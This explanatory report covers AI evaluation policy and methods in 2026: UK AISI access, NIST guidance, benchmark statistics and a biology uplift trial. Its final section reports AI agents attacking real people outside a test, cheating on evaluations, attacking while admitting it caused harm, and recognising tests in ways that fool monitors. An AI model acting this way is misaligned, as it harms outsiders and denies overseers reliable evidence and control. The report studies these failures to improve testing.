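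The security reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding flaws can reveal weaknesses in government networks, and any country would want to repair its own first. But a short exclusive period for the US leaves British networks exposed for longer, and it removes a second group of testers who might notice what the first missed. In the joint tests of 2024, the two institutes' challenges ranked the same models differently, which is a good reason to have both.

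On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give the UK early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That was 17 days after the first report, longer than a full tier 1 test takes, including checking and reporting. Any model released in the meantime had already missed its pre-release test.

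The dispute probably prevented less testing than it might have, because UK AISI had paused its own highest-risk hacking tests after an incident it reported in August, in which AI agents acted outside their task. It resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The dispute mattered more because it showed that the institute relies on a promise companies made at Bletchley, and those companies have to consider the wishes of a government that can do them far more harm than the UK's can.

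A British law requiring access would help less than it seems to. The UK could make testing a condition of selling a model there, and companies would not want to lose a market of nearly 70 million people. But if the US government told a company to withhold a model and the UK government told it to submit the model, the company could obey both by launching later in the UK while people elsewhere used it. The UK also has little power over a developer that publishes a model abroad for anyone to download. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on privileged access and do more work that doesn't depend on it, such as building testing tools and helping British firms that evaluate AI.

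### Best practice before legislation

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper followed Prime Minister Andy Burnham's commitment at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

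The institute argued that AI had improved faster than several practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now arise while a company is still developing a model. Testing just before release, the original idea, comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or testing.

UK AISI's approach is to work with developers on technical practices and controls that could later form the basis of formal standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". This is a sensible way to begin, since the institute needs the companies' cooperation. Companies may accept advice more readily from engineers who have tested their models, but they are also free to ignore it.

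On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. In the same letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the rules were on reporting such incidents. In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with UK AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee also planned to compare what it heard with the protections in a new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

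That committee published its first findings on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work but pointed out that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Voluntary cooperation, the MPs wrote, doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps, including:

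- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- weak controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release
- no duty to produce evidence of safety before release, or to report incidents afterwards
- no power to restrict or halt a model's use

The government had promised to deal with at least part of this by putting UK AISI on a statutory footing. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan, calling it a critical step towards the power and independence the institute needed. Two years later, the institute still has no legal right to see a model.

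The first gap the committee listed was that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. A law on access would let the institute insist on testing every new model, but its staff would still have no agreed result at which a minister should act. Governments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, so the reply would be due in January 2027.

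## From a test score to a claim about risk

Suppose Parliament did define an unacceptable result, and a minister had to act on any model that scored 75% or more on a test of dangerous biology knowledge. A new model scores 70% on the test's 200 questions. The minister can't be sure its true score is below 75%, because another 200 questions of the same kind might have given 76%. Even an exact score would be of little use unless a high score means the model would help somebody do harm.

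NIST and its counterparts abroad have written guidance for testers on these problems. A group of researchers addressed them more directly with an experiment testing whether AI helps novices do difficult biology in a laboratory.

### NIST asked for measurement before it had methods

NIST's risk framework of January 2023 has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST asked organisations to test AI systems before release and regularly afterwards, starting with the most significant risks, and to write down which risks they couldn't measure. It conceded that the industry had no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk. It also warned that organisations can oversimplify or game a metric, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use.

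A company could therefore follow the framework faithfully and produce a number that nobody else could interpret. Three years later NIST began to publish more specific documents, none of them binding:

| Document | Subject | Published | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | 30 January 2026 | Draft, comments closed 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for test results | 19 February 2026 | Published report |
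| AI 800-4 | Monitoring of AI systems in use | March 2026 | Published report |
| AI 200-2 | Design of evaluations for many kinds of AI | 7 August 2026 | Draft |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps people do a task | 24 November 2026 | Draft, comments until 22 February 2027 |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the draft of AI 800-2, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests as "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked readers which of its recommendations were established and which were emerging, and when other kinds of test would be more useful. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

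### What a score of 70% is worth

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual estimate of the random error in its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about ±6.4 points, so it runs from roughly 64% to 76%. The minister's 75% is inside that range. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, or 800, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

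The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 sets of five, with each set about one research paper. A model that misunderstands the paper may get all five wrong, so each extra question in a set adds less information than the first. If the correlation between answers in the same set is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error rises to 5.6 points and the interval widens to ±11.

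Language models add another source of variation, because the same model may answer the same question differently the next time. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that testers often publish one accuracy figure without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions.

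Two hypothetical models that both score 70% on a 200-question test illustrate the difference. The first always gets the same 140 questions right and the same 60 wrong. Repeating the test gives 70% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, but its score on 200 new questions could easily be several points higher or lower. The second has a 70% chance of getting any question right. Its score changes from run to run, but averaging ten runs cuts the standard error to about one point. That average also predicts its score on new questions, because every question is equally hard for it.

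Real models fall in between. Their variance has one part from differences between questions and another from inconsistent answers to the same question, and only the second part shrinks with repetition. With k runs of each question:

standard error = √((variance between questions + variance within questions / k) / n)

At 70% accuracy, the two variances add up to 0.21. If they are equal, ten runs reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy from 3.2 points to 2.4. A thousand runs would reduce it only to 2.3, so past a certain point the tester needs new questions to reduce it further.

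Language models can have the same average score on two tests but fail in different ways. NIST found this in results from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. They answered each table question more consistently across attempts than each logic question, but some table questions were much harder for them than others. An inconsistent model may be good enough for an attacker, who can try again, but not for a hospital that acts on the first answer. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers sent NIST findings on the reliability of AI agents, which they considered directly relevant to its advice on benchmarks.

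AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method that other sciences have used for decades, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them gives the chance of a right answer:

ln(chance right / chance wrong) = ability − difficulty

If a model has ability 1.5 and a question has difficulty 0.5, the difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of a correct answer. The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full table of results. NIST did this for 22 leading models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals than with simple averages. The method requires extra assumptions, which may be wrong.

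In the difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the models, but the question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different things are hard for models and for people, or the labels were unreliable. Both possibilities make it harder for a tester to infer from "expert-level" questions that a model has an expert's ability.

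A tester comparing two models should give them the same questions. Suppose one model gets 70% of 200 questions right and the other gets 76%. If they answered separate sets of questions, the confidence interval for the gap would be about −3 to 15 points, so the lower-scoring model might be the better one. If they answered the same questions, the tester can focus on those that only one model got right. If the higher-scoring model alone solved 20 and the other alone solved 8, the interval is about 1 to 11 points.

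### The computing limit can matter more than chance

None of these intervals covers the effect of the tester's decision about how much computation to allow. An agent working on a hacking challenge writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again until it succeeds or reaches its limit. Testers normally count reaching the limit as a failure. As the UK institute found in 2026, raising the limit can change both the scores and how fast models seem to improve. Invented figures show how that can happen:

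| Tokens allowed per task | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| 10 million | 46% | 60% | 14 points |
| 100 million | 47% | 72% | 25 points |

Progress from the older model to the newer one looks small at the lowest token limit and large at the highest. The older model's score has levelled off, so 47% is probably close to its best. The newer model's score is still rising at 100 million tokens, so 72% is a minimum estimate of what it can achieve.

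Reporting scores at several computation limits avoids much of the confusion, but someone still has to decide which limit is relevant to the risk. A state spy agency can afford far more computation per target than a teenager can. Computation also gets cheaper, so a limit that matches a teenager's budget this year will be too low next year.

### A precise score can measure the wrong thing

With 200,000 independent questions, the interval around 70% would shrink to ±0.2 points, and the test might still have little to do with danger. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A tester who concludes from a biology score that a model makes an attack more likely is assuming that:

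- the model would do about as well on similar questions outside the test
- the questions cover the knowledge that would-be attackers lack
- a novice could get the same answers out of the model, and notice the wrong ones
- the novice would have failed without the model

The standard error indicates only how well the score generalizes to similar questions. Any further conclusion from the score depends on the test's design and on evidence from outside the test.

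Many benchmarks are weak even at the start of this chain. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Many were meant to measure qualities whose definitions are vague or disputed, such as reasoning or harmlessness. If two researchers define "harmless" differently, a model can be harmless on one test and harmful on the other even if neither test contains a mistake.

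A model may also have seen the questions during training, in which case the score partly measures memory. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text. Keeping questions secret makes them harder to memorise but no more relevant to a real danger.

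The most useful check on validity would be to compare test results with how models later behave in use. NIST lists as an open research question how well pre-release tests predict a system's performance, risks and effects after release. It adds that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

Answering that question requires good data from systems in use, and AI 800-4 gives little reason to expect such data soon. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that it is often unclear what to monitor or how, and that there are no standards for judging a monitoring programme. Metrics also differ between uses, which makes it hard to build common tools. One participant complained that the uncertainty in monitoring results is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". If the bank, the hospital and the developer each record different things about the same model,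 nobody can easily check whether its benchmark score predicted any of them.

### What the international network agreed

Nine countries and the European Union are members of the network of government testing institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK took over as coordinator. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

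In February 2026 the members published their points of agreement. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) summarises these as principles on reproducibility, transparency and setting objectives. The members did not settle how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, or how much testers should disclose.

The first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests and builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2. An evaluator should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then justify the choice of benchmark. Several of these steps closely match Bean and colleagues' proposed checklist. The evaluator should also read some of the questions by hand, check that the benchmark has enough of them, and avoid benchmarks so easy that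 all the leading models score near the top.

The network sensibly holds that evaluators comparing models should mark all answers in the same way but need not always use the same prompt. If the purpose is to learn the most each model can do, a prompt that happens to suit one model will understate what the others can do.

NAAIMES also recommends checking automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. If a marking program rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, for example, a model that actually gets 70% right will score 64.5%. Adding more questions won't correct this, because the program will make the same kinds of mistake on those too. The network also warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to pick things a machine can mark, and may end up measuring those instead of what they cared about.

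The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of agents, experiments with human participants, or how to interpret results. The members have therefore agreed on much of how to produce a score, but not on how to get from a score to a claim about risk. They also left open whether versions of a test that use less computation count as good practice, which is an important gap for small evaluators.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that individual members have since offered to some of the open questions. Singapore's institute argues for realistic test environments that include the whole system a customer uses. Canada's wants evaluators to publish as much as possible about their purpose and methods, while withholding details such as test questions on weapons or hacking. France's recommends starting with light tests and asking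 beforehand which results would change a decision. By asking that, the minister could have found out before testing that 200 questions were too few to tell 70% from 75%. The network plans to turn to agents next.

### An experiment with 153 novices

Many biology tests exist because people fear that AI could give an untrained person skills that used to take years to learn. President Biden's 2023 order listed this among the things that make a model dangerous. A human uplift study tests this possibility more directly than a benchmark can, by comparing how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model.

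*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant skills. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

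Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with safety training but no instruction in how to do the work. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

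| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

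One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The companies might prefer a reassuring result, so it helps that the researchers fixed the main measure beforehand and assessed the samples blind.

### What nine completions can rule out

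This result is too uncertain to show that AI didn't help, because only nine people in the whole study completed the core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

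The study was much too small for completion rates this low. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, so they expected about 75 people per group to give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the actual internet rate of 6.6%, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The study therefore can't show that there was no such increase. To have the planned 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, it would have needed roughly 350 people per group.

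Four of the 77 people completed the work, so the 95% interval for the true completion rate is about 1% to 13%. That excludes both the 40% that the planners assumed and the 27% that a panel of biologists and experienced forecasters predicted. The study is therefore good evidence that these models did not enable even a quarter of novices to do this work in eight weeks. It is only weak evidence against a large relative increase from a low rate.

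The result is reassuring if the danger is that almost anyone could do it. But if the danger is that a few more people could, a rise from 7 in 100 to 12 in 100 would be serious, and the study can't exclude a rise of that size. The 2023 order set no figure for how large a rise would matter, and Hong and colleagues note that there is still no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of the group completed that task. But the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders, and the researchers tested four tasks. With four independent tests, the chance of getting at least one P value below 0.05 by luck is about 19%. Comparing only regular attenders also weakens the random assignment, since AI may have affected who kept attending.

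When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. These results aren't independent of one another, as coin tosses would be. The same people appear at every step, and nobody reaches a late step without passing the early ones, so a small lead at the start can carry through to nearly all of them.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools results across tasks while allowing for differences in skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after finding that the planned one had too little data, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result, but it is still the best single summary of the study. These models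 probably gave novices a modest benefit, and a very large average benefit is unlikely.

### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

By the time of the trial, leading models were already beating experts on several biology benchmarks. Specialists write benchmark questions in clear, technical language, and the answers are checked against a marking key. But a novice in the laboratory has to work out what to ask, and has no key for identifying wrong answers.

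The participants' records fit this explanation. Models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but asked for the right ones about as often as people without it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group grew less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like.

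Participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Some hardly used AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to it. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have changed the result.

The two kinds of evidence therefore serve different purposes. A benchmark run by skilled testers indicates how much a model could help someone who knows how to use it. It takes days, and testers can repeat it for each new model. The trial measured what novices achieved, including their mistakes, but it needed a laboratory for a summer and produced nine completions. If a model does badly on a well-designed benchmark even after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, a trial is probably unnecessary. If it does well, only something like a trial can show whether people can put the knowledge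 into practice.

The trial was a stand-in for the real danger. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. All of this makes success easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks or get help from others.

### The next models need their own trial

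The newest models in the study were GPT-5, which arrived about two weeks before it ended, and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived four days before it ended. By September 2026 the same companies were selling GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, because models were improving, people were getting better at using them, and developers were building specialised biology tools.

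How much a newer model would help depends on what held the novices back. If the problem was wrong answers about sequences and materials, better models may fix it, and the next trial could have very different results. Better text would help less with a lack of manual skill, although a model that uses live video to correct the user might teach some of that too. The study found evidence for both explanations but can't separate them, partly because participants chose which tasks to attempt and when.

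A later trial also needs a different comparison. In 2025 the researchers had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep the internet group free of AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary searching, a group without it resembles fewer real people. An official deciding whether to allow a new model wants to know how much it adds to the models people already have, which could be very little even if AI as a whole helps a lot. Deciding how well to guard laboratory supplies instead depends on how much AI helps in total, which requires a different comparison group.

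Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) drew on the experience of 16 practitioners to describe how changes in models, baselines and users complicate such trials. Some of their co-authors also worked on the 2025 study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework from the social sciences that separates four kinds of validity. By those standards, the Boston trial is strongest on whether AI caused any difference in the main outcome, because it used random assignment and blind assessment. It is weaker on whether the numbers were large enough to support a conclusion and whether the tasks represent the real danger, and weakest on whether the result applies to other models and people.

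In November 2026, three years after the 2023 order, NIST published a first draft on how to measure such help, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" means super intelligence. The draft is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

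## Models that recognise tests, cheat or act outside them

A bank's credit model gives an applicant the same score whether the bank is deciding on a loan or a validator is running a check. Most regulators' demands in the early 2020s assumed the same of AI in general. The assumption no longer holds for the most capable models, which write out plans, run programs and respond to what they find, including signs that they are in a test. This can spoil the evidence in several ways:

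- If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results describe only how it behaves in tests.
- If it cheats, getting the marks without doing the task, its score overstates its skill.
- If it acts on systems outside the test, real people bear the risk, and the run no longer measures the skill the testers chose.

### Passing without doing the task

In a hacking test scored by hidden flags, a model can pass without breaking into anything if the testers accidentally left a copy of the flag somewhere. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. One run with cheating in each evaluation would be enough for that finding, so it doesn't show that most runs involved cheating.

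Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 challenges, 15 of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if the testers count every pass and 45% if they disqualify those 15. Its real ability is probably in between, because it might have solved some of the 15 without cheating. If last year's model passed 50 without cheating, the testers can't tell whether the new one is better.

Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating. If a model succeeds by using a password that a tester left in a file by mistake, the result does not show how it would do against a real network. But employees also leave passwords in files, and finding them is a skill an attacker would want. Someone has to read the record of the run to tell whether the model cheated or showed that skill.

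### The UK institute's July incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI had seven models attempt a hacking challenge in 122 runs, to compare a new practice network with an older one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the testers gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They did this to see the most the models could do, and because a capable human attacker would also have internet access.

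In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI tools to pick up. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

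On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. They occurred in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs, about nine per model. A model with none in nine runs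 could still have a true rate of up to 28%, so these models may be no safer.

The institute traced the behaviour partly to its own choices. The challenge was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible by permitted means. The testers hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because they didn't think models with alignment training needed to be told. They had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and were slow to reconsider. But agents acted this way even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake in the instructions doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

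### What changed by 1 October

The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had made three changes, and the AI Security Institute reported on 1 October that it had made them, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre:

- Testers must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the institute controls more tightly what agents can reach.
- Monitoring built for the purpose watches each run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task.
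- The institute redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its task, and added checks that the intended solution works.

AISI (2026) later stated the principle behind these changes: a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

With internet access restricted, an agent that can't download a tool may fail a challenge that a criminal's agent would pass, so a low score may now partly reflect the restrictions. Keeping copies of common tools inside the practice network would help, but the testers would have to guess which ones an attacker might use.

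Other testers had the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. That scan missed a set of records containing the fourth case, which happened in January but was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

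According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Its chief executive agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The UK incident makes the original explanation less convincing, because the internet access there was deliberate and some runs had correct instructions.

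OpenAI also had incidents. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed training its most advanced models in October, after tightening security and barring internet access during training.

### Attacks on people the model called simulated

During the UK incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If the model attacked because it lacked information, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at UK AISI and published the results in October 2026 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

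An agent on a long task periodically summarises its history and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, using a simulator with no internet access to produce every response. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within its task and whether it would harm anyone.

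With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause real harm. A tester who had only questioned them would have missed the attacks. The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

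The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

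This reading is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what produced the behaviour. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to check.

They also built 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. In each, the model had a permitted target and had already failed several times. The researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

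| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
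| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier or if it were more capable. The rates did rise with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

### Better training or better recognition of tests?

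Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise what the researchers were testing. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or recognition explains the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently credit the drop to better alignment.

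Testers can't tell from attack rates alone whether a model has become less inclined to attack or more likely to suspect a test. Suppose a model attacks in 25% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 24.5%. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 96% of runs, they will measure 1%.

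The 25% and 96% figures are invented, but the researchers did find signs that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as one. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. The model may also have considered the possibility without believing it, and its suspicion alone doesn't show that it acted differently.

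Good results are still hard to interpret when a model often suspects it is being tested. Testers could look only at the runs in which it voiced no suspicion, but that would leave 40 out of 1,000 runs of the invented successor. If none of the 40 contained an attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as 7%. Those runs may also be unusual in other ways.

Good behaviour in tests can mislead if a model suspects a test more often there than in ordinary use, because it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. A model that suspected a test just as often while working for customers, and behaved well each time, would be safe for as long as the suspicion lasted. Testers can measure suspicion in their own tests, but to measure it in ordinary use they would need a developer's records of customers' work.

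Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. It might have attacked less in a setting it took to be real, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person whom it described as simulated.

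### Can good behaviour in tests show that a model is safe in use?

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several claims together: that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults it knows about are unlikely to cause great harm, and that a severe, pervasive fault nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic also expects its safeguards, including monitoring, sandboxes and code review, to stop much of the harm from faults that appear only in some situations. It acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report covers events up to 15 July,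 ten days before the first unsanctioned action in the UK tests.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also judged, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

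They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic attack is safe in that respect, even if it behaves well only when it suspects a test. As models improve, this inability offers less protection, and Anthropic would have to rely more on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

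It is also hard to prove that a model's abilities are limited. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails a test may have held back, so Anthropic has to argue separately that its models have no strong hidden abilities.

The UK findings support METR's doubts about monitoring. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss bad behaviour that the reasoning seems to justify. Järviniemi and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's own analysis, that the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents for this reason.

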